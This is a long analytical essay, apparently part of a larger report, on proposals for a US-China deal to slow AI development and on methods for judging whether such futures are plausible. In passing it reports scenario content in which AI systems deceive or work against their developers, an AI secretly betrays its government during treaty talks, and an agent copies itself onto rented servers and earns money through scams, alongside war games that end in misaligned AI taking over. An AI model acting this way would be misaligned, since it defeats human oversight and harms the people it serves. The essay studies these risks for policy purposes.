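If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, AI 2040 proposes extending the pause. But its reasons for not going more slowly from the start also limit how long an extension could last. Alexander notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years, and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. AI 2040 also calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might gain a decisive advantage in somewhat more than a decade. That time would be nearly up by 2040.

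### Mutually assured compute destruction

Chips that pile up during a slowdown would speed up any race that followed. Kokotajlo thinks a company that stopped a year short of superintelligence in 2029 might need only a month to reach it if the deal collapsed in 2033. AI 2040 therefore proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*, in which each power can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began. This is meant to return everyone to roughly the compute they had before the deal if it collapses.

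One way to let the United States and China disable each other's new compute is to design chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival government. Politicians might fear that someone could hack such a system, so AI 2040 also suggests a cruder method, in which China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal breaks down, each country sends forces to seize the other's data centres. The staff would presumably wreck the chips before the other side could take them, so both countries would lose their new compute without having attacked each other's territory. A Chinese missile strike on data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, would be much more likely to start a world war.

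Canadians and Mongolians might not want to host this arrangement. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the scenario treats both countries as convenient locations. He also thinks it underrates Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own interests and leverage and would bargain hard. Kokotajlo answers doubts about Canada by saying that another country could take its place, since a host would gain money and some real power over AI. That is a decent reason to accept, but a host with soldiers near the data centres could destroy them too, so Washington and Beijing would have to agree on whom to trust with that power.

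### What has to go right

AI 2040 puts the chance that governments carry out Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compared to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo calls the estimates guesses. He recommends the plan because he thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the race continues.

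AI 2040's least secure assumption is that the American government will adopt the scenario's recommendations within about three years and keep to them through several elections. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement also asked why a government that believed superintelligence was near would leave it to private companies when it could take them over.

Kokotajlo has already changed his mind about how the deal should start. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that domestic politics might drive AI policy more than rivalry with China does, and Kokotajlo largely agrees. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. For example, it could require frontier companies to use 80% of their compute for customers and only 20% for research and training, down from what he thinks is about half today. He guesses this would slow progress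 by 25% to 50%. China would gain a little ground, but much of its progress comes from copying American work, so it would slow down too.

The plan also needs secret projects to stay small or be discovered. The authors considered a case in which the Chinese government hides smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station. They concluded that such a project could not overtake the open ones within a few years, although it could do a great deal over decades. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about this, and many of the authors had different intuitions while writing it.

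Kokotajlo argues more generally that if 100,000 hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years, today's largest companies could do it in months, so anyone who fears secret projects should fear the race even more. This is a good reason to prefer the plan to a race, but it doesn't show that the plan would work, because if 100,000 chips were enough, both might end badly.

The group has also run about 100 war games. Most begin a few months before AI can automate AI research, and they usually end with superintelligent systems that could take over if they were misaligned. The players quite often agree to shut AI down, but normally too late. About ten games began with the United States and China already informally committed to something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. They are weak evidence about whether the two countries would make that commitment, because the organisers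 supplied it at the start.

The failed games may be more informative. In roughly two of them, the players limited compute without opening up the research, and learned little about alignment over several years. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over.

### Who decides what is too dangerous?

Once the deal is in effect, the authors worry most that regulators will mistake a dangerous system for a safe one and approve it. Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese company that develops AI which keeps learning on the job. The new method makes the AI much more capable but undermines existing alignment techniques. The work shows up immediately in the published logs. American officials want it stopped, but the Chinese regulator thinks it is fine.

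The deal has no court, vote or agreed test to settle the matter. The United States can complain, impose tariffs or, as a last resort, destroy the compute. Kokotajlo expects the pressure to increase with the danger, so that the most frightening projects don't go ahead. He hopes governments will develop a more formal process later.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that nuclear deterrence relies on much clearer signals than the AI deal would. American and Russian radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can see it. Whether the AI deal had been breached would often be a matter of judgement on which experts disagree. Governments might know from the logs exactly what a company had done and still argue about whether it was dangerous.

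A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined how the proposed regulation could fail without anyone cheating. An Indian company publishes a new training method, which a lenient regulator has approved. Its model seems slightly cleverer, although standard tests don't show it. The American agency that should investigate has 200 staff and a backlog of other complaints. By the time it raises the issue, companies in Europe and the United States have probably copied the method. Everyone keeps scaling it up, and a month later there are signs that it may make models more inclined to scheme. The reader doubts that regulation of this kind could slow progress by more than a factor of two.

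This is a more serious problem than an open breach, because no single step is alarming enough to justify wrecking the world economy. Kokotajlo replies that any plan to build superintelligence relies on somebody's judgement, and that his at least gives regulators more time, more information and rival experts to argue each side. His plan does seem better in this respect than a race, in which companies would largely judge themselves.

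### What would Washington give up?

Total research transparency would give American methods to China. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession, but thinks it is a smaller one than it seems, since Chinese intelligence has probably taken many of the secrets already. The United States would keep its lead in compute, which the deal would partly lock in. The negotiators could also change the terms if either side thought them unfair.

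American security officials may not find this persuasive. If they believe China is stealing the companies' secrets, they could decide to protect those secrets better rather than publish them. Friedman also doubts the timetable, in which monitoring equipment goes from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

*AI 2040 transparency plan* compares some alternatives. Companies could publish their research with sensitive parts removed, which would protect some secrets but make it harder for the public to judge whether a system was safe. They could keep their methods secret and continue training, which would leave the public hardly able to judge at all. Or governments could ban large-scale AI research, leaving no new methods to reveal. Kokotajlo would also accept independent auditors who could inspect the companies' records directly. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary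 auditing would probably be enough.

He thinks total transparency is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen. But much of the rest depends on it, and *Total research transparency would be nice* calls it the plan's "beating heart". Without it, safety researchers would learn less from one another, and rivals would be slower to notice cheating and to catch up. If negotiators gave it up to save the deal, the plan would be much weaker.

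### The danger of stored compute

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI might improve, thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because the incentives to retaliate differ. A country under nuclear attack has little to lose by firing back. But if China broke the AI deal, the United States could spare China's data centres in the hope of keeping its own.

A simple model shows why this matters. Washington would destroy the compute only if

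p × H > C

where p is the chance that the Chinese project ends in disaster for the United States, H is the harm that this would do, and C is the cost of losing America's own new data centres. If C is a tenth of H, a risk above 10% justifies destroying the compute. If AI has come to run most of the economy and C is half of H, the risk has to exceed 50%. Economic growth therefore gives both countries more to lose if the deal collapses, but it also makes the threat that protects the deal less believable.

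Kokotajlo accepts that a government might break the deal. He thinks this would happen only if the risk looked fairly low, perhaps after real progress on alignment, and that the world would still have gained several years to prepare. But people might have misjudged the risk. The country that broke the deal might then have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before the deal, and other countries would have very little time to correct their mistake.

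Davidson would restrict new data centres instead and let algorithms keep improving. If that deal collapsed, the rivals would need time to build data centres before they could go much faster. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but still prefers his own version, because governments can destroy chips but can't undo the discovery of an algorithm. He also thinks that new kinds of AI are more likely to defeat safety techniques than more copies of a familiar one, and that spare compute would let developers use methods that were safer but ten times less efficient. The choice between the two plans depends largely on whether the deal is more likely to collapse or to hold while somebody makes a dangerous discovery.

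### Better algorithms on fewer chips

Controlling data centres would matter much less if someone found a way to train dangerous AI on modest hardware. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks this will probably happen if researchers can keep sharing ideas. Many of the field's greatest advances, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, spread because their discoverers published them. The reader wants governments to vet AI researchers and make it a crime to spread advanced knowledge, which is almost the opposite of total transparency.

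Plan A includes limits on algorithmic research. It argues that secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, but it is open to stricter measures if there is the political will. Secrecy could also make the deal less stable. If only the American and Chinese governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out.

AI 2040's authors had hoped that transparency itself would slow research, because companies would invest less in discoveries they had to share. But companies would still get to use their own discoveries first, and scientists would gain recognition by publishing. Co-author Romeo Dean has since accepted that regulators would have to do most of the slowing. The plan therefore depends even more on regulators, whose mistakes the authors already consider its most likely cause of failure.

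### Would it be safer to stop for longer?

Under Plan S, existing models stay in use but nobody creates new ones. Regulators would have no new systems to misjudge, and society would have longer to adapt. Even then, Kokotajlo expects existing AI to change the world over the following 20 years about as much as the internet did. He considers Plan S a serious option and much better than Plans C or D.

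He prefers Plan A mainly because he doubts that a full stop would last. A new president could abandon it, and the race would resume with little progress on alignment made during the delay. A secret project would also be more dangerous if everyone else had stopped. Staff at MIRI, which wants an international halt, worry about an earlier stage of Plan A. They expect people to approve AI systems that only seem aligned, before the plan produces the honest AI researchers it relies on.

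A reader of the announcement suggested that governments make a stop harder to reverse by destroying many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories use. If the agreement then collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training cutting-edge AI again might take 10 to 20 years. One of the authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a project with 100,000 hidden chips could be close to automating AI research by 2040. The reader thought that spies would probably find such a project, and that most of its chips would fail after about five years anyway.

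Kokotajlo says he might recommend something much closer to Plan S if he became convinced that governments could keep a deal stable for decades.

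## Which other routes to coordinated AI development have been described?

Staff at MIRI have already drafted an agreement much like Plan S. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) instead proposes building up controls gradually through four institutions. The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, has an ending in which a frightened American company slows down.

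Two explorative sets of scenarios also include cooperation as one outcome among several. They are *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), by the UK Government Office for Science, and *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. The table includes one cooperative future from each.

| Route | Who acts first | Trigger | What it limits | How the limit ends | Likelihood, according to the authors |
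|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | Leaders accept that the danger is real | Large training runs, and research towards superintelligence | Alignment research builds up years of success, among other conditions | No figure; the political will is missing |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | One American company and the officials overseeing it | A leaked memo about a deceptive AI | Use of the most dangerous model | Researchers come to trust its successors | No figure; the race ending seemed more plausible |
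| Belfield | National governments | None; each step builds on the last | Unsafe, insecure or secret training runs | It stays, but the threshold rises | No figure; "years or decades" |
| CFG, *Licensed utopia* | The United States and China | An AI agent escapes, and later a leading company asks for a ban | Public release at first, then capabilities above a ceiling | Treaty members vote to raise the ceiling | None given |
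| Government Office for Science, *Augmented Growth* | Allied countries | Dangerous incidents | Unsafe systems, through shared standards | No end described | Outside the project's scope |

Unlike AI 2040, none of these five futures comes with a probability.

### A worldwide halt

The MIRI draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ basic arithmetic operations (*FLOP*). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need official approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the limit. Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so Scher and colleagues set the limit low. People could still use existing models and develop specialised AI, such as self-driving systems.

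A limit on compute alone would become less effective every year, because the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year as researchers find better methods. At that rate, in three years a training run at the limit could achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, which is more than GPT-4 took. Single discoveries can also bring sudden jumps, as the transformer did when it delivered the equivalent of about two years of ordinary progress. The draft therefore bans research that leads towards superintelligence, although Scher and colleagues think such bans are normally a bad idea. They expect enforcement to be easier because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

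The halt also has to cover everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. If both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would therefore offer other states security and access to AI for permitted uses, impose sanctions on those that refused, and disrupt their projects by other means if sanctions failed.

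Before lifting the halt, the coalition might want to see a strong record in alignment research, expert agreement that the methods work, controls against misuse, and a single development project that the whole world could monitor. The draft leaves the exact conditions open. The United States and China, as the first members of the coalition's executive council, would presumably decide whether they had been met. The two countries might also end the halt for a worse reason, if they came to fear a rival's secret project more than superintelligence.

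*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes an agreement reached without an accident to prompt it. It advises against merely keeping the option of a shutdown open, because the danger may not become much clearer before it is too late. Scher and colleagues think leaders would act if they understood the risk, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough. But an American leader can accept that figure and still doubt, like Vance, that China would pause too. The draft does have a staged version, which starts with transparency and confidence-building and would require less of leaders at first.

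### Four institutions, one after another

Belfield describes a series of steps that don't require a sudden change in attitudes. Governments first regulate companies at home. A developer planning a training run above about 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft, has to notify its government. Later it also has to show that the run is acceptably safe and get permission. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, then makes these national rules consistent and checks that governments apply them. Under a third arrangement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries that pass the agency's checks may import advanced chips. Finally, the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together in secure facilities.

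Access to chips gives companies and governments a strong reason to take part at every stage, because so few firms can supply the chips. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the sensitive goods in nuclear trade have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme would make much less sense if frontier AI stopped needing such huge concentrations of compute.

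The United States has since moved backwards on the first step, frontier regulation. In September 2024 Belfield could describe such regulation as US government policy, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. The Government Office for Science now describes the American approach as growth-first and unregulated. This is a problem for a sequence in which each institution builds on the one before. The allied project has a different weakness. It leaves agreements with adversaries until its last phase, and until then China might well see the project as an attempt to win the race.

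### A slowdown of about four months

In *AI 2027*, researchers at a fictional company called OpenBrain find signs that its best model, Agent-4, is working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, causing a public outcry, and the government sets up a joint committee to oversee the company. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down, although a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

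OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds a less capable model whose reasoning people can read. The new model still speeds up AI research, but 20-fold instead of 70-fold. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the government closes the projects of five American rivals and sells OpenBrain most of their compute. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, about four months later than in the race ending.

In one scenario, American and Chinese diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator in December 2027. The talks fail because neither government wants to be seen giving in or trusts the other to comply. The two governments sign a treaty in the summer of 2028, but their AI systems negotiate it, and the Chinese system secretly betrays its government. The only coordination that people achieve themselves is among American companies and the US government.

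The AI Futures Project never recommended this path. Its members wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible, and then looked for a way people might stay in control from the same starting point. They also tried to write an ending much closer to one they could endorse, in which both countries' leading projects stop after clear evidence of misalignment and people negotiate the treaty, but they could not make it feel realistic. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an otherwise admiring review, objects that even the published slowdown contains "wildly optimistic miracles".

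### When cooperation is one outcome among several

The Government Office for Science scored five scenarios for 2030 on six axes, each from 1 to 5: AI capability, access to the best systems, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation.

| Scenario | Capability | Security | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 5 |
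| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 1 |

A score of 5, at the high end of the cooperation scale, means that countries agree on shared standards but still compete strategically and use AI for military purposes. In *Augmented Growth*, accidents and misuse have pushed allies, including the EU, to adopt common safety rules. Compliance with the wider international rules is only partial, and governments increasingly suspect one another of cheating. Cooperation makes AI safer in this scenario but doesn't slow its development, and AI advances until it can complete tasks that would take an expert a month or longer. In *Transformation Economy*, technical research makes AI nearly as secure with hardly any cooperation.

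The office added *Augmented Growth* in 2026 to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, so its inclusion is not evidence that such a future is likely. The scenarios leave out British government action because officials are meant to test their own policies against them. As one exercise, the office suggests choosing a preferred future and working backward to the steps that could lead to it.

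CFG gives each of its five scenarios two endings, which makes it easier to see what cooperation depends on. In *Diplomacy*, an AI agent called Nova copies itself onto rented servers in 2027 and makes about $140,000, mainly through scams and theft. Governments hold a summit and agree to fund safety research together. In 2029 the most cautious American company announces that it cannot make its newest model safe, and asks the US and Chinese governments to ban models above a certain level of capability. The two countries' leaders agree to a weaker rule, under which companies may keep developing stronger models but may not release them to the public.

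In one ending, *Licensed utopia*, researchers learn to detect deception in AI systems and then to prevent it. A treaty follows in 2031, under which licensed companies accept inspections and pay a 25% tax that the member countries share. In the other ending, *Unstable pause*, AI systems stop reasoning in readable language and alignment research falls behind. By 2031 both governments are using the unreleased models for their own research, each hoping to get ahead. Both endings start from the same agreement between the same two countries and differ mostly in whether the alignment research succeeds.

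CFG's *Arms race* scenario also ends in cooperation. In 2028 China proposes a pause on military AI, and the United States refuses because nobody could verify it. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan then leads to a nuclear standoff, after which both sides accept a partial pause. They still can't verify it with any confidence, but the standoff has made having no deal look worse.

### Steering without a treaty

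A coalition might not need a treaty if it could change which technologies are developed first. The Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit, has described two futures for 2035 along these lines. In one, developers concentrate on *tool AI*, powerful systems that help people with science and government but don't pursue their own goals. In the other, many independent groups develop defences, such as better cybersecurity and protection against pandemics, faster than attackers can exploit AI.

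Defensive technology needs much less coordination than tool AI, because a company can sell better security software whatever its rivals do. But a company that makes only tools has to compete with companies whose agents do the whole job, so a world of tool AI might need a law or a pact.

Scher and colleagues doubt that defence would be enough. Some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may remain cheap to carry out and nearly impossible to stop. Even where defenders would eventually win, AI systems could probably attack infrastructure before anyone had secured it. Defences against outsiders would also do little about a superintelligence that its own developer could not control.

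In *A bright winter*, one ending of CFG's *Plateau* scenario, AI has become a cheap and useful everyday tool by 2029 without any AI treaty. Progress slows because good training data runs short and investors lose interest, not because anyone chose this outcome, and the slower pace gives most people time to adapt. In the scenario's other ending, one last enormous training run succeeds, and within months hackers are using a freely available model with its safeguards removed. The United States, the EU and China then hurriedly ban the open publication of large models, but they can't recall the ones already online.

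### The case against slowing together

Some people think coordinated slowing would do more harm than good. Andreessen argues in his manifesto that any slowing of AI will cause deaths that AI would have prevented. Scher and colleagues accept that the halt they propose would sacrifice useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and give up America's lead, but they think the danger justifies these losses. Someone who considers extinction a remote possibility would see certain losses in exchange for a speculative benefit.

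Slowing could also make AI less safe. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would probably backfire, partly because alignment researchers learn by testing their ideas on real models. In CFG's *Unstable pause*, outside researchers can study only older models, which may be too simple to hide deception the way the newest ones do. In the Government Office for Science's *Slow Burn*, falling investment also holds back safety research, and institutions could be unprepared for a later breakthrough. But that slowdown comes from technical limits and a market slump rather than an agreement. An agreement could set money aside for safety research and give trusted outsiders access to unreleased models, so this objection applies most to a badly designed pause.

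The office also warns that slower progress could make China more likely to overtake the United States. This is a serious objection to the United States slowing down on its own, but it has less force against a limit that binds both countries, unless China cheats.

Coordination also raises the question of who would hold power. MIRI's draft would centralise AI infrastructure, monitor training runs and track researchers, all of which a government could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present path is worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. Their argument holds only if somebody can control it, which they do not expect on the present path. Cooperative scenarios can concentrate power too. A few licensed companies dominate AI in CFG's *Licensed utopia*, and in *AI 2027* a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials ends up overseeing half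 the world's AI compute.

### What has to happen first

In most of the scenarios where cooperation makes progress, a frightening event comes first, and it must cause enough alarm to prompt action without doing too much damage. Nova's escape, for example, alarms the whole world but does little lasting damage. A coalition cannot arrange such an event, but it can have an agreement ready for one, which is part of the purpose of MIRI's draft. Belfield's sequence does not depend on a frightening event. Belfield explains fairly well why other countries would follow, since they need the chips, but not what would bring the United States back to the first step.

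The good outcomes in both *Licensed utopia* and the *AI 2027* slowdown also depend on lucky research results. Researchers soon get a working lie detector for AI, and solutions to the most urgent alignment problems follow within months. If alignment took 20 years, as MIRI thinks it might, both arrangements would have to survive several changes of government, and neither scenario shows how.

The largest gap in these scenarios is that they don't explain why fear would lead to restraint rather than a faster race. China is close behind in both *AI 2027* and the Government Office for Science's *Take-Off*, but similar leaks have different results. In *AI 2027*, a leaked memo about a deceptive model leads to a slowdown. In *Take-Off*, a leaked memo suggests that the leading AI system tried to copy itself to an outside server, but the people in charge dismiss the concerns and carry on.

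## How can one judge whether a wanted future is plausible?

A leaked memo about a dangerous AI leads to restraint in one published scenario and changes nothing in another, and a skilled writer can make either outcome convincing. Readers therefore need tests that don't depend on the writer's skill. They can ask separately whether there is evidence that the outcome could happen, how likely it is, and whether anyone could bring it about, because the answers often differ.

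### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

Shell's planners avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s. Assigning them properly requires a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes. The planners thought nobody could write such a list for the distant future, because nobody has yet thought of everything that might happen. Other schools of scenario planning insist on probabilities. In *cross-impact analysis*, for example, experts estimate the probability of each event and then how much each event would change the probabilities of the others.

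In *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, Derbyshire defends planning without probabilities. He draws on G. L. S. Shackle, an English economist who proposed asking how surprised people would be if something happened. Degrees of surprise don't have to add up to 100%, so thinking of a new future doesn't make the old ones less believable. In Shackle's theory, a chain of events is only as surprising as its most surprising step, whereas its probability falls with nearly every added step. A long scenario can therefore seem plausible at every step and still be very unlikely.

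But a government deciding how much to spend on preparing for an AI treaty needs to know whether the chance is nearer 1% or 30%, and "plausible" covers both. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, think some distinctions the field has accepted for decades are unproductive, although they call their own proposals tentative. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, combined scenarios and probabilities in a workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. The organisers described four possible states of the world in 2030 and drew on forecasters and subject experts for probabilities. This division of labour seems sensible, because scenarios help people notice what could happen and forecasts can put numbers on precisely defined events within them.

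### Evidence that something could happen

Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, distinguish plausibility from probability, consistency and desirability. They consider a scenario plausible enough if there is sufficient evidence that it is "occurrable". They propose indications for judging this and illustrate them with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona.

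It makes more sense to judge a scenario by the least supported step it can't do without than by the average of the evidence. In AI 2040, for example, the evidence varies a good deal from step to step. International inspectors already visit nuclear plants, so inspectors in chip factories would be only partly new. Devices that block large training runs exist as early prototypes, but this is weaker evidence because no government has yet tried hard to defeat one. There is no close precedent for rival powers letting each other read their leading companies' research logs as the work happens. The plan relies on all three steps, so averaging the evidence would make it look more plausible than it is.

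### Feasible for whom?

Evidence that something could happen doesn't show that anyone could make it happen. The political philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith argued in 2012 that a claim about feasibility has four parts: an agent, an action, an outcome and a context. The claim that an AI treaty is feasible is therefore incomplete until someone explains who could do what to bring it about, and in what circumstances.

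Gilabert and Lawford-Smith use "feasible" in two senses. In the *binary* sense, an outcome is feasible unless a hard constraint, such as logic or the laws of nature, rules it out. In the *graded* sense, outcomes are more or less feasible depending on how likely an agent is to bring them about if it tries. Soft constraints, such as weak institutions or a hostile public, make success less likely, but they can change. No hard constraint rules out an AI treaty, so the dispute is about how feasible one is in the graded sense.

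If an outcome happens only when someone tries to bring it about, then

chance of the outcome = chance that someone tries × chance of success if they try

Suppose governments have a 10% chance of seriously attempting one treaty and a 60% chance of succeeding if they do. They have a 90% chance of attempting another, but only a 7% chance of succeeding if they do. Both treaties have about a 6% chance of being achieved. The main obstacle to the first is that governments are unlikely to attempt it, while the second would probably fail even if they tried.

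A forecaster can treat the American president's willingness to negotiate as one more fact to estimate. But if the president refuses to negotiate because forecasters put the chance at 6%, the reasoning is circular, since the 6% already includes a guess about what the president will do.

The test is harder to apply to coalitions because no single agent can try for everyone. Almost any agreement looks feasible if "trying" means that every government tries. If it means that one government tries, feasibility depends on how the others react, which is usually what people disagree about.

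The climate researchers Jessica Jewell and Aleh Cherp made the idea more practical in 2020 by asking what is feasible, when and where, and for whom. An analyst first breaks a pathway into specific actions, then estimates the political and economic burden of each in a given place, and then asks whether the people responsible could bear it. Jewell and Cherp complain that other researchers dwell on benefits and motivation, and so mistake what is desirable for what is feasible. By their standard, even if an AI agreement would make everyone safer, an analyst still has to know how heavy the burden would be on a president who restrained some of the country's most valuable companies, and whether the president has the authority and the votes to do it.

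Past cases help to show which sacrifices are bearable. In 2021 Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell compared pathways to 1.5°C of warming with 43 episodes and pledges of declining fossil-fuel use in large energy systems. In half of the pathways, coal use in Asia fell faster than in any of those cases. A future without precedent may still be possible, but whoever proposes it has to explain how it could happen. For AI, much depends on the choice of comparison, since banning a weapon that few armies wanted is much easier than limiting a profitable technology with thousands of uses.

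### The Hamburg method

The fullest attempt to judge whether a wanted future is plausible comes from CLICCS, a climate research cluster at the University of Hamburg. In three reports, its researchers have asked whether the world will plausibly reach *deep decarbonisation*, meaning net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. They examine whether society is moving towards this future, not what should happen to make it plausible.

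The researchers begin with a model of how societies change, and choose ten *social drivers*, large processes that push towards the chosen future or away from it. CLICCS's *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook 2023* lists the questions they ask about each driver. Would it support deep decarbonisation if it stayed on its present course? Do current conditions help or hinder it? Is it changing direction, and what would make it change? Does it produce anything that other drivers can use, such as a court ruling that activists can cite? The researchers then compare the evidence with their model and reach an overall judgement, which they call a conjecture.

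The table gives the verdicts of Engels, Marotzke and colleagues (2024), in *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook 2024*.

| Social driver | Direction | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| UN climate governance | Towards decarbonisation | First call to move away from fossil fuels, but pledges still imply 2.5–2.9°C of warming |
| Transnational cooperation | Towards | More initiatives, but no shift |
| Climate regulation | Towards | New EU laws, but targets remain too weak |
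| Activism | Towards | Steady pressure, but also polarisation and prosecutions |
| Litigation | Towards | Cases in more countries, with signs of a backlash |
| Knowledge production | Towards | More usable evidence, but also disinformation |
| Media | Unclear | Wider access to information, good and bad |
| Corporate responses | Away | More targets, poorly implemented |
| Fossil-fuel divestment | Away | Investors rarely carry out their announcements |
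| Consumption | Away | No structural change |

Six drivers support decarbonisation, but none supports it strongly enough to reach net zero by 2050. Engels and colleagues therefore judge deep decarbonisation not plausible, the same conclusion as in the 2021 and 2023 reports. The main revision concerns divestment, which supported decarbonisation in 2023, but by 2024 pressure on investors had eased and new investment in fossil fuels was rising sharply. According to the 2023 report, keeping warming well below 2°C could still become plausible if governments and companies closed the gaps in ambition, implementation and knowledge. In July 2026, CLICCS's *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook* page still described limiting warming to 1.5°C as not plausible.

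The researchers have also changed what they mean by "plausible". CLICCS's *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook 2021* called a future plausible if its researchers expected it to unfold "with appreciable probability". The later reports avoid probabilities for social change because the researchers think nobody can estimate them soundly over several decades.

The distinction between moving in the right direction and moving far enough would be very useful for judging AI scenarios. A law that makes companies report accidents is a step towards regulation, but it might not bring a training limit accepted by both the United States and China any closer. The Hamburg researchers also found that activity can grow without much result. Climate conferences, targets, lawsuits and standards multiplied and increasingly reinforced one another, yet global emissions kept rising, and opponents of climate policy borrowed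 some of the same tactics.

The method has no formula for combining ten verdicts into one, so a different team could weigh the same evidence differently. It also suits gradual change better than sudden change. The researchers avoid *social tipping points*, thresholds after which change speeds itself up, because they see no evidence of a major one that supports decarbonisation. They warn that relying on such thresholds risks mistaking what is desirable for what is plausible. That warning is fair for scenarios in which an AI agreement depends on a well-timed accident. But governments sometimes change course after a shock, and researchers who judge mainly by current trajectories would probably consider an AI agreement implausible until shortly before it happened.

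### Why detailed futures seem more likely

Any of these judgements can go wrong because added detail can make a story seem more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations that year. The estimates averaged 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second.

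This cannot be right, because relations break down in every future where both events happen, and also in some where Poland is not invaded. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the *conjunction fallacy* in a 1983 paper. Adding the invasion makes the story less probable, but people find it more convincing because it gives a reason for the breakdown.

Kokotajlo's scenario scrutiny depends on detail, because a vague plan hides the steps that won't work. But the same detail that helps a critic find a weak step may make the whole scenario seem more likely to other readers. "The United States and China limit AI in 2029" is at least as probable as any version that also explains how an accident persuaded them, though the more detailed version will often feel more probable.

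The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that people may take "probable" to mean something like "believable", in which case their answers aren't mistakes. People make the error less often when asked how many cases out of 100 would turn out a certain way. A reader of AI 2040 might therefore ask in how many of 100 worlds like ours the two governments would open their data centres by 2029.

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues found that the effect can reverse when the outcome is hard to picture. Imagining catching an invented disease made it seem more likely to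 students when its symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. People might therefore underrate the chance of a lasting AI agreement, which would consist mostly of inspectors finding nothing wrong year after year, and overrate the chance of a dramatic escape by a rogue AI.

*Wishful thinking* means judging something more likely because one wants it. In a 1951 experiment by Rose Marks, children guessing whether the next card would have a picture on it predicted a picture more often when it would win them a point. But Krizan and Windschitl reviewed the research in 2007 and found surprisingly little good evidence outside such guessing games. Voters do tend to expect their own candidate to win, but the cause may be their like-minded friends and sympathetic newspapers rather than desire. Similarly,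 someone who hopes for an AI treaty could be too optimistic about it because they work with others who hope for one.

### Multiplying the conditions

Calculating the chance that all of a scenario's conditions hold helps guard against being misled by a persuasive story. Suppose the five conditions a coalition needs are independent and each has a 60% chance of holding (an invented figure). The chance that all five hold is then 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a forecasting AI that used similar reasoning to put the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040 at 7%, because the biology, timetable, public adoption and measurement would all have to work out.

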